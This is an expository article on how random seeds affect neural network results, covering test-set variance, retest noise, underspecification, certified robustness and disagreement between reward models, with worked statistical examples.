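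Jordan explains this by showing that a trained network's errors on different images are almost independent. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If each image is like a separate biased coin, the variance of the test error over n images is

variance = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points after 64 passes, and the observed value was 0.149. Results for pairs of images also closely match what independence predicts. In one pair, 36.2% of runs labelled the first image correctly and 60.7% labelled the second correctly, so independence predicts that 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among nearly 50 million pairs, only five differed from the prediction by more than two points.

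If some runs were better overall, their errors would rise and fall together, and the observed variance would exceed the prediction. Jordan proves that this excess, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, meaning a run's accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.033 points, so its variance was about 20 times smaller than that of test-set accuracy. After only 4 passes, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points, the formula predicted 0.22, and the estimate for true accuracy was 0.52, so those runs did differ in quality.

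The networks still differ on individual inputs, even when their overall accuracy varies little. For example, 36.2% of runs label one image correctly, so whether a given run gets it right depends on chance.

### Deriving the variance from calibration

Jordan traces the variance to a property called class-wise calibration. If training is calibrated, then among all the images that 30% of runs label "cat", 30% really are cats. Other researchers had already found that this roughly holds for neural networks.

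With two classes, calibration gives a simple formula. Take all the images that a share q of runs assign to class 1:

- A fraction q of these images belong to class 1, and a share 1 − q of runs get them wrong.
- The other 1 − q belong to class 0, and a share q of runs get them wrong.

The average error rate on these images is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). On any one of them, a run is wrong with probability q or 1 − q, depending on the true class. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with either probability is q(1 − q), exactly half the average error rate. This holds for every q, so the average variance per image is half the overall error rate. Averaging n independent errors divides the variance by n:

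variance of test error ≈ error rate / 2n

Jordan's full theorem adds a term to the short formula, (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the true error rate, which is very small for well-trained classifiers. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test images, the short formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. The textbook formula for the variance, error × (1 − error) / n, gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points because it treats every image as equally hard.

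Jordan tested the formula on all 511 ways to divide CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups, and it explained 99.6% of the variation in results between these tasks. For k classes, the paper proves only that the variance is at least the error rate divided by nk. In the main ten-class experiment, this gives a minimum standard deviation of 0.075 percentage points, about half the value Jordan observed.

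By the same argument, two runs give different answers on the images above with probability 2q(1 − q), which is also the error rate. Calibrated training should therefore make the disagreement rate equal the error rate, with any number of classes. In the weight decay experiments in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, the two rates were within one percentage point of each other in all four cases.

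A follow-up experiment in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) tested the link between variance and calibration by running a much faster training recipe 10,000 times per setting. Averaging each network's answers over shifted and mirrored copies of an image cut the standard deviation on the test set from 0.157 to 0.128 points. As the theory predicts, calibration error rose, from 0.031 to 0.053. True accuracy again varied little, by 0.037 points without the averaging, although this recipe makes only about ten passes through the data. The variation in true accuracy therefore seems to depend on how fully training has converged, not on the number of passes.

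### Where seeds do differ in quality

Jordan's 2023 study found two exceptions to the rule that all seeds are about equally good. One is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, the standard deviation between runs was 0.80 points on the test set but only an estimated 0.21 points in true accuracy. For the larger model, it was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 in true accuracy, so nearly all the variation reflected real differences in accuracy. Lambert's advice to train several seeds and keep the best would therefore help with the larger model. With the smaller one, the 15% of seeds that scored highest on validation data beat the average on test data by just 0.09 points.

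The other exception is distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on several kinds of image. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test photographs, 0.071 on a newer set collected to match them, 0.179 on photographs of objects in unusual settings, and 0.257 on sketches. Among 50 runs, the best and worst will typically differ by more than a percentage point on sketches. A run's accuracy on one kind of unfamiliar image barely predicted its accuracy on another, except where both sets contained many sketches.

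Variation between runs also depends on training settings. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the standard deviation of test-set accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but increased the estimated variance in true accuracy fivefold. The standard deviation on a test set can therefore change little even when the real differences between runs grow a lot.

### Retest noise

When a trained system can behave differently each time it is tested, some of the apparent difference between seeds is noise from the test. An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same image, but a robot's behaviour varies somewhat between attempts, and a chatbot that samples its words at random can answer the same prompt differently.

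Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured this noise on a cheap robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Cowling tested the same trained network twice on the same ten arrangements of the balls, and did this twelve times. In 40 of the 120 resulting pairs of attempts, one attempt succeeded and the other failed. The expected number was 44 if every attempt was an independent draw at the network's average success rate, so the result on a single arrangement was barely repeatable. The total scores of the two tests differed by 2 successes out of 10 on average. Cowling calculates that two sets of ten attempts must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

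Many differences between seeds are hard to interpret because the same network can score differently when retested. Cowling compared the spread between networks with the spread expected from independent coin flips, where a ratio of 1 means no extra variation. For two of the four types of robot policy, the ratio was 1.3 or 1.4, which is consistent with chance. For a third, Diffusion Policy, it was 3.0, but repeated tests of the same networks already gave a ratio of 2.2. The network from one seed succeeded 7 times out of 10, then only twice when Cowling retested it six days later.

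Recording more than success or failure helped explain the differences between seeds. With 200 training demonstrations, four seeds of the SmolVLA policy succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 out of 10 attempts. The arm never started moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of those attempts, respectively. Once it did start, success rates were similar across seeds, so the seeds seem to have differed mainly in whether the arm moved at all.

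Researchers can measure retest noise by testing at least some of their networks twice. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models fine-tuned on hard problems, separates the spread between training seeds from the spread between evaluation seeds. Evaluation seeds change only the random choices made during testing. If retest noise is independent of the training seed, subtracting its variance from the variance of the observed scores estimates the variance due to training.

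### What the seed setting controls

The spread across seeds measures only the variation caused by random choices that the seed changes. The spread reported in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* accidentally left out the effect of data order, but researchers can also hold the order fixed on purpose. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports five runs of a small language model with different initial weights and the same data seed. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, averaged 13.85 with a standard deviation of 0.046. The run behind the paper's main result was the worst of the five.

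A single seed can also control more than one source of randomness. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trains probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's hidden layers. One seed set both the probe's initial weights and the division of the data into training and test sets, so the spread across seeds mixes training noise with variation in which examples ended up in the test set. In the paper's main runs, however, the code left the probe's initial weights unseeded.

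A simple check is to train twice with the same seed and compare the weights. Any difference comes from hardware arithmetic or from a random choice that the seed does not control. The next step is to change the seed and confirm that the initial weights, the order of the first few batches and the dropout pattern all change.

### Crossing the seeds of different stages

Chatbots are trained in several stages, each with its own randomness. Repeating only the last stage with different seeds can miss most of the variation between full training runs. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.692, 0.677 and 0.672 for three seeds of a final training stage, starting from the same earlier network. The paper notes that these figures do not measure the variation of the full pipeline.

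A crossed design combines every seed of one stage with every seed of the next. Suppose a developer pretrains three networks and fine-tunes each with the same three fine-tuning seeds, with these invented accuracies:

| | Fine-tuning seed 1 | Fine-tuning seed 2 | Fine-tuning seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed A | 68 | 67 | 69 | 68 |
| Pretraining seed B | 70 | 72 | 71 | 71 |
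| Pretraining seed C | 72 | 74 | 76 | 74 |
| Average | 70 | 71 | 72 | 71 |

If the effects of the two seeds were additive, network A with fine-tuning seed 1 would score 71 − 3 − 1 = 67. It scores 68, so the leftover is 1. Six of the nine leftovers are 1 or −1, and the rest are zero. The squared leftovers sum to 6, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives a leftover variance of 1.5.

The row averages have a variance of 9, but this includes a third of the leftover variance, or 0.5, so the variance due to pretraining is 8.5. The same correction to the column averages, which have a variance of 1, leaves 0.5 for fine-tuning. Pretraining therefore accounts for 81% of the total variance of 10.5. A developer who had only network A would have seen scores of 67 to 69, with a standard deviation of 1, and could not have discovered the whole pipeline's standard deviation of 3.2 by running more fine-tuning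 seeds.

Some of the leftover variance arises because a fine-tuning seed can suit some pretrained networks better than others, and the rest is noise. Separating the two requires repeating the tests or the training within each cell. Eisenstein and colleagues' five pretrained models made a five-by-five version of this design possible for reward models.

Policy training adds a third stage. If a developer trains one policy per reward model, a bad policy could be due to the reward model or to chance in policy training. Training three policies on each of the nine reward models would separate these two causes. This requires 27 policy runs but still only three pretraining runs, which are usually the most expensive.

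### How many seeds are enough

Researchers often use three seeds, which gives a very poor estimate of the spread. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. This was larger than the effect of most of the changes to data and training that they had been trying to interpret. Other measures varied much less. For example, the typical length of the model's reasoning was between 132 and 152 words in all three runs.

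If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation σ, given an estimate s from m seeds, is

s √((m − 1)/χ²_high) to s √((m − 1)/χ²_low)

where χ²_low and χ²_high are the points that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With three seeds these points are 0.051 and 7.38, so the interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. More seeds narrow it as follows:

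| Seeds | Multiply the estimate by | Interval for an estimate of 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 | 2.3 to 27.7 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 2.6 to 12.6 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 3.0 to 8.0 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 3.3 to 6.4 |

The number of seeds needed to compare two recipes depends on σ and on the difference Δ between their average scores. For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use

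seeds per recipe ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) σ / Δ)²

If σ is 4.4, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, requires about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points requires about 40. But σ is uncertain, and across its interval the number of seeds per recipe needed to detect the larger effect ranges from 3 to about 400.

Three seeds can still show that a ranking is unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines 34 scores for sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a network's hidden activity into simpler parts. The researchers trained several variants with three seeds each. The same variant ranked first with all three seeds on only nine scores, and on another nine a different variant ranked first with each seed.

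The bell curve may also be the wrong model. Two of the Greek runs were almost equal and the third was nearly eight points lower, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. The low run also failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. If one run in ten fails like this, a set of three runs has a 73% chance of including no failures, and a set of ten has a 35% chance.

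## Equal test scores, different behaviour on new kinds of input

In some experiments, networks trained with different random seeds had nearly equal scores on a standard test but differed by more than 50 points on unfamiliar inputs. In other experiments, changing the seed made very little difference.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training recipe underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Nothing in the recipe favours one of these networks over another, so arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which one the developer gets. This matters when the networks behave differently on other data.

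Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. A standard model has two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. If it is 0.2 per day, β = 0.7 with D = 2 fits the counts as well as β = 0.25 with D = 20. But at most 4.5% of the population is infected at once with the first pair, compared with 48% with the second. Gradient descent can end at either pair, depending on the value of D it starts from.

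D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour the wrong solution. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink improves predictions on the training data, so every accurate network will tend to use it, whatever the seed. When the training recipe is underspecified, some networks may lack a fault that other, equally accurate networks have.

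Developers may then be able to remove the fault without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks predicting kidney injury from hospital records relied on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine more than the patient's health. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the timestamps predicted just as well on the standard test.

### Two early experiments

In their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on a separate collection of about 300 million images, on ImageNet 30 times. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the standard test does not cover. Most used the standard test images with strong artificial damage, and one used ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs of objects in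 unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

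Accuracy varied over 20 times as much between the ResNet-50 runs on pixelated images as on the standard test. The random choice of test images can't explain this, because with 50,000 images and independent errors it would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. A run's accuracy on the standard test was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged images.

Accuracy on ObjectNet's unfamiliar images varied by only 0.2 points between runs, even though two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers on 51% of them, compared with 25% of standard images from the same classes. BiT's larger scale did not remove this variation between runs, since its accuracy varied more than ResNet-50's when the contrast changed.

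In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had found an even wider spread in a language task. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the network has to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the last layer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and pairs of runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of its examples on average.

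In MNLI, a sentence that implies another often shares most of its words, so a network can do well by looking for shared words. McCoy and colleagues therefore used HANS, a test that includes many pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped in this way, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Across the whole category of misleading pairs with shared words, it ranged from 5% to 55%.

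A new seed changed the outcome for only some of the constructions in HANS. Where the shortcuts gave the right answer, every run scored at least 93% in each main category. On passive sentences, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" followed by "The student stopped the doctor", all 100 runs made the same mistake and none scored above 4%.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of these 100 networks. The networks that did fairly well on the misleading pairs lay in a different basin from those that relied on shared words, with a loss barrier between them. Fine-tuning from identical pretrained weights had therefore led to at least two distinct solutions.

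D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT, using five pretraining seeds and 20 fine-tuning runs from each. Standard accuracy again stayed within about one point, and its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was only 0.07. They also report an F statistic for each test, which compares the variation between pretraining seeds with the variation among fine-tuning runs from the same seed. With 20 runs per seed,

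pretraining variance / fine-tuning variance ≈ (F − 1) / 20

On HANS, F was 4.95, so the pretraining seed accounts for roughly a sixth of the total variance. On a test with spelling errors, F was 25.1, so the seed accounts for just over half. Whether pretraining or fine-tuning matters more therefore depends on the behaviour.

### Later evidence for stability

Later work on language models found much more agreement between seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run had its own initial weights and data order, and processed about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Within each size, the runs reached similar accuracy on standard benchmarks and went through the same phases of training at about the same time. Their hidden layers also held similar amounts of information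 about grammar and meaning.

The researchers classed a run as unusual if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. Only two of the 50 runs met this criterion, both of models with 410 million weights, and in both the training loss had suddenly jumped. The criterion depends on the spread within each group, so it can identify unusual runs but cannot show that the spread is small.

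Individual answers varied much more between runs than average accuracy did. The researchers compared each run's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of the first run, and Cohen's kappa was about 0.5. If the questions have four options and the models choose each equally often, two runs with this kappa agree on about 62.5% of the questions. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, perhaps because all the models began with the same wrong answers. It fell to 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000.

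Model size and word frequency both affect how similar a language model's predictions are across random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that different training runs give to the next word. These probabilities first became more similar across runs, then diverged sharply. They slowly converged again late in training for larger models, but never did for the smallest. Predictions for frequent words and for function words, such as "the" and "of", converged more reliably than those for rare words and content words.

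Results on grammar tests are similar. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds in 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. The median gap between the best and worst seed was only 0.02 on a learning score from 0 to 1. The few phenomena with larger gaps tended to be ones the models were less accurate on overall.

### Differences that appear only after fine-tuning

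Pretrained models that look alike can still respond differently to further training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, fine-tuned the public PolyPythias models on facts about invented people, cities and countries. The test questions required the models to combine two facts they had learned separately. Across pretraining seeds, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for models with 160 million weights and from 30% to 54% for models with 410 million. The range for the larger models may include the two runs with loss jumps, but none of the smaller models' runs had such jumps.

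Yang and Park's main experiment used an artificial world, which let them train many more models. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements didn't include the cities' coordinates, so the models had to learn the map indirectly. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test used examples that mixed cities from the two groups.

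The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. On new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning, the median model reached 89%, and models that failed the mixed test did as well as models that passed. For most models, changing the fine-tuning seed had much less effect than changing the pretraining seed. Neither the initial weights nor the data order was enough by itself to produce a good model. When Yang and Park combined the initial weights of one run with the data order of another, the original runs' scores did not predict the results.

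To find the cause, they copied the internal map of one of the best models into two poor ones by training them to match its hidden activity. Accuracy on mixed examples rose to 27% and 28%. When they instead trained a poor model to match the good one's outputs, the two models' predictions became more alike, but accuracy stayed at 7%. Models with similar outputs on the pretraining data therefore did not necessarily learn the new task equally well. This evidence comes mostly from very small models, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large in big ones.

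### An extreme case: certified robustness

The widest recent spread is in certified robustness, a property that ordinary training does not directly target. A classifier is robust at an input if no small change to that input alters the predicted class. A program called a verifier tries to prove this for every change that alters no pixel by more than a limit ε. Certified robustness is the percentage of test inputs for which the proof succeeds.

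Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. They stopped each run once it reached 99.4% test accuracy, so the standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.057 points. They then ran a verifier on 100 test images per network. For perturbations of up to ε = 0.007, certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Le and Cao reported a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks.

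Part of this spread comes from the choice of limit. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. If the networks differed by only about 0.001 in the size of change they could withstand, the standard deviation would therefore be close to the one observed. The verifier also stopped after five minutes per image, so some of the images it failed to certify may have been safe. The large difference in what the verifier could prove may therefore exaggerate the difference in how the networks behave.

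The spread is still a problem for research that compares methods by this measure. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness and found that the largest gains ranged from 2 to 10 points, reported without confidence intervals. However, seeds may matter less in those papers because they use special training methods, while Le and Cao used ordinary training. In a second experiment, on images of frost on Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

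### When the spread is large

Networks trained from different seeds tend to behave alike where the training data often require a particular behaviour. For language models, this includes handling common words and basic grammar, which appear constantly in pretraining data. The digit classifiers only had to give the right label, and many networks can do that while differing in how much change to the input they withstand. Few MNLI examples penalise the shared-word shortcut, so networks can also differ in how much they rely on it. Preference data can similarly leave a reward model underspecified.

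Both outcomes can occur in the same training runs. All three of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek models reasoned in Greek, as their training examples did, but their scores on logic questions ranged from 35.6% to 56.2%. In one case, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that a model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, but did not affect its results on false or undecidable statements. The model answered "unknown" instead of "true", which Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute to a shift in its default answer, not a loss of reasoning ability.

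Unstable training can make accuracy vary widely between runs, even on familiar inputs. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports ten fine-tuning runs of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on a dataset of arguments. Accuracy averaged 69.7%, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. Developers can detect this variation with the standard test if they train with more than one seed.

A pass-or-fail limit, such as the one in the robustness test, also widens the spread of scores when many networks are close to the limit, because small differences between networks then cause large differences in score.

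### Training many seeds and keeping the best

If seeds differ, an obvious response is to train several and keep the one with the best score. How well this works depends on how much of the difference is real. Suppose each score is the network's true quality plus independent test noise, and let ρ be the correlation between the seeds' scores on two test sets of the same kind and size. If scores follow a bell curve, then on average

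lead on new data = ρ × lead on the test used for choosing

where the lead is the chosen seed's advantage over the average seed. The best of ten seeds typically leads by about 1.5 standard deviations on the test used for choosing.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, ρ is about 0.05 for the fully trained image classifiers. Their lucky seeds were no better on new images, and the best of ten seeds would gain only 0.01 points. For the larger BERT model in the same paper, ρ is about 0.86, and the best of ten seeds would keep about 3 points of its 3.4-point lead. The true gain may be smaller, because some of that model's variation came from runs that failed badly, and choosing the best seed mainly avoids those.

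Le and Cao measured this correlation for certified robustness by splitting their 100 images into two halves. They report correlations of 96.3% for digits and 45.5% for Mars frost when comparing their results with earlier work, but their detailed results range from 96.6% to 98.9% for digits, and from 31.1% to 83.4% for Mars frost depending on ε. A digit classifier that did well on one half would therefore almost certainly do well on the other. The Mars result is much less clear. With only ten networks, the 95% interval around a correlation of 45.5% runs from about −24% to 84%, and at most values of ε the spread between the networks was only slightly larger than independent errors on 100 images could produce.

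Even when seeds' scores on two halves of one test are highly correlated, the best seed may not do well on a different kind of input. In D'Amour and colleagues' language experiments, the networks that did best on one stress test were usually not the best on another. Yang and Park found that choosing models by pretraining loss was little better than choosing at random. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that did best on the mixed examples. Yang and Park did better with a simple test of whether the answer to the new task could already be read from the pretrained model's hidden layers. The top tenth of models on this test included seven of the 15, still fewer than half.

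Stopping bad runs early would reduce the compute needed for the search, but it is hard to do reliably. In PolyPythias, the weight statistics of the two outlier runs diverged from those of the other runs long before the outliers' accuracy fell. However, predicting final accuracy well required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Le and Cao object to choosing the best seed even when the differences between seeds are real. They argue that a large gain from changing the seed gives little reason to think the network has learned the structure of the problem. This is a fair warning about inputs the developer has not tested. The proofs still hold for the chosen network on the certified images, regardless of how the developer found it. But the percentage certified will be too optimistic as an estimate for new images unless the developer measures it again on fresh data.

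### Testing a network and testing a recipe

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test of one trained network is evidence about that network, not about its architecture or training method. A researcher who had trained only one of McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models could have reported that BERT never handles swapped subjects and objects, or that it usually does, depending on which one it was, and either report would have been correct about the model tested.

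When a developer retrains a system, for example to add new data, the new network is another draw from the networks the training recipe can produce, even if the recipe is otherwise unchanged. Testing the old network on more inputs gives a better estimate of its error rate, but doesn't show how much the next network will differ.

Testing a recipe requires several complete training runs. If m independent runs all pass a test, the failure rate of the recipe could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

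1 − 0.05^(1/m)

When a network from one training run passes the stress tests, the upper 95% confidence limit on the training recipe's failure rate is still 95%, so a single pass is almost no evidence about the recipe. Ten passes in ten runs lower the limit to 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 passes in 59 runs. Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model that many times, so the practical alternative is to stress-test every network they intend to use.

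## How reward models differ from seed to seed

Some of the variation in scores between reward models trained from different seeds is harmless, and researchers must exclude it before measuring the rest.

### What preference data cannot fix

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding any function of the prompt, C(x), to all the scores leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. More preference data cannot determine C(x), so its value depends on the starting weights and other incidental details of training.

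The two invented models below make identical predictions about both comparisons.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, better response | 2 | 7 |
| Prompt A, worse response | 0 | 5 |
| Prompt B, better response | 3 | −1 |
| Prompt B, worse response | 2 | −2 |

Both models score the two responses to prompt A two points apart and the two responses to prompt B one point apart. Model 2's scores are 5 higher than Model 1's for prompt A and 4 lower for prompt B. Yet the correlation between the two columns is −0.52, which looks like strong disagreement. A developer who kept only responses scoring above 1 would keep three of the four with Model 1, including both responses to prompt B, but only the two responses to prompt A with Model 2.

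The constant has no effect when a single model chooses among responses to one prompt, as in best-of-n. It doesn't change the optimal policy in reinforcement learning either, because it shifts the average reward on a prompt by the same amount for every policy. It does cause problems when someone compares raw scores between models, or takes the lowest or median score from several of them.

Eisenstein and colleagues remove this freedom by adding a small penalty to the loss for each pair:

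loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + η (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

They set η to 0.01. On prompt A, Model 2 has a preference loss of 0.13 and a penalty of 0.01 × 12² = 1.44. Shifting its scores from 7 and 5 to 1 and −1 removes the penalty and leaves the preference loss at 0.13. The same penalty would shift Model 1's scores from 2 and 0 to 1 and −1, so their raw scores would match too. On prompt B, both models would give 0.5 and −0.5.

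A large η would distort the scores. Suppose people prefer one response to a second and the second to a third. The penalty on these two pairs is zero only if the first and third responses have equal scores, which contradicts the ranking. The penalty applies only to training prompts, so the offset on a new prompt depends on how the network generalises, which can again vary from seed to seed.

### Five pretraining seeds, five fine-tuning seeds

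Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how seeds affect a reward model. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing stretches of web text, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights). They then fine-tuned every copy five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size, 225 in all.

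Two of the tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from a helpful assistant. In the third task, the models learned to judge whether one text supports another, from labels on single examples instead of comparisons. These labels fix the absolute score, so the models for this task needed no penalty. The table gives average validation accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across the 25 models in brackets.

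| Weights | Reddit summaries | Helpful replies | Factual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 (0.3) | 66.7 (0.7) | 86.7 (0.9) |
| 770 million | 69.3 (0.7) | 68.5 (0.4) | 88.3 (1.2) |
| 3 billion | 71.4 (0.8) | 69.2 (0.6) | 91.3 (0.5) |

The seed hardly matters by this measure. The researchers used validation data to choose the best checkpoint from each run, which may have made the accuracies slightly more alike.

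They then drew n responses per prompt from a policy, chose the response that one reward model scored highest, and scored it with the other reward models. The results for the 3-billion-weight summary models were as follows.

| Summaries drawn | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining seed | Score from models with a different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
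| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

With only one summary there is nothing to choose, so the average scores are equal. With 64, the model that chooses the summary scores its choice 2.21 points higher on average than a single draw. The improvement is 89% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 76% as large when scored by models with a different one. Across both preference tasks and all three model sizes, with the largest number of candidates tested, these figures range from 89 to 94% for the same pretraining seed and from 74 to 81% for a different one.

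The models' choices differed more. The next table gives the percentage of prompts on which two reward models picked the same one of 16 responses. Two random choices would match on about 6% of prompts.

| Weights | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Summaries, different pretraining seed | Replies, same pretraining seed | Replies, different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 70 | 45 | 62 | 41 |
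| 770 million | 65 | 39 | 58 | 41 |
| 3 billion | 57 | 40 | 55 | 44 |

In every case, two models from different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time. Their agreement stayed roughly the same as model size increased, while agreement between models with the same pretraining seed fell on both tasks. The fine-tuning seed therefore seems to matter more in larger reward models, but three sizes with five pretraining runs each are weak evidence for a trend.

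Two reward models can choose different responses without disagreeing seriously, since several of the 16 may be almost equally good. Among the 3-billion-weight summary models, a reward model gave its own choice an average score of 2.45 and the choice of a model from another pretraining seed 2.02. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.43 points means a 60% preference, so on average a model rated the other's choice only somewhat worse than its own.

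Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked agreement during reinforcement learning on the summary task. Every 2,000 steps, they drew five summaries per post from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and was lower between models with different pretraining seeds than between models that shared one. Part of the fall may come from the policy's summaries becoming more alike, rather than from the reward models disagreeing more. When the true differences between summaries are smaller, even small errors can change the ranking.

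Each pretraining seed also determined which text a copy was trained on, so the results measure the effect of repeating pretraining on a fresh sample of similar text. They can't show how much of that effect comes from initialisation alone.

### Ten scoring layers on one network

Banerjee and colleagues used a design that needs much less compute and varies far less of the network. They trained Gemma-2B-it, a small Google language model already trained to follow instructions, as a reward model until the loss reached 0.3. They then froze the network, added nine final layers alongside the original, and trained all ten final layers for half a pass through the preference data. Each layer computes its own score from the same 2,048 hidden values and has its own loss. All ten are trained on the same batches in the same order, so the nine new layers can differ only because of their starting weights.

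The researchers tested the ten scorers on four parts of RewardBench, a standard benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. For each preferred response, they calculated the variance of the ten scores. The average variance was above 4 in every part, or a standard deviation of about two points. For comparison, when one response scores two points higher than another, the probability that it is preferred is 88%.

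The researchers also calculated the variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, to check whether arbitrary constants could explain the spread. If the constants were the only cause, this variance would be zero, but it was substantial.

However, the check does not rule out differences in scale. If one scorer gave exactly twice the scores of another, their gaps would differ on every pair, but they would always rank the responses the same way. The variance of the gaps therefore cannot show how often the ten scorers would rank responses differently.

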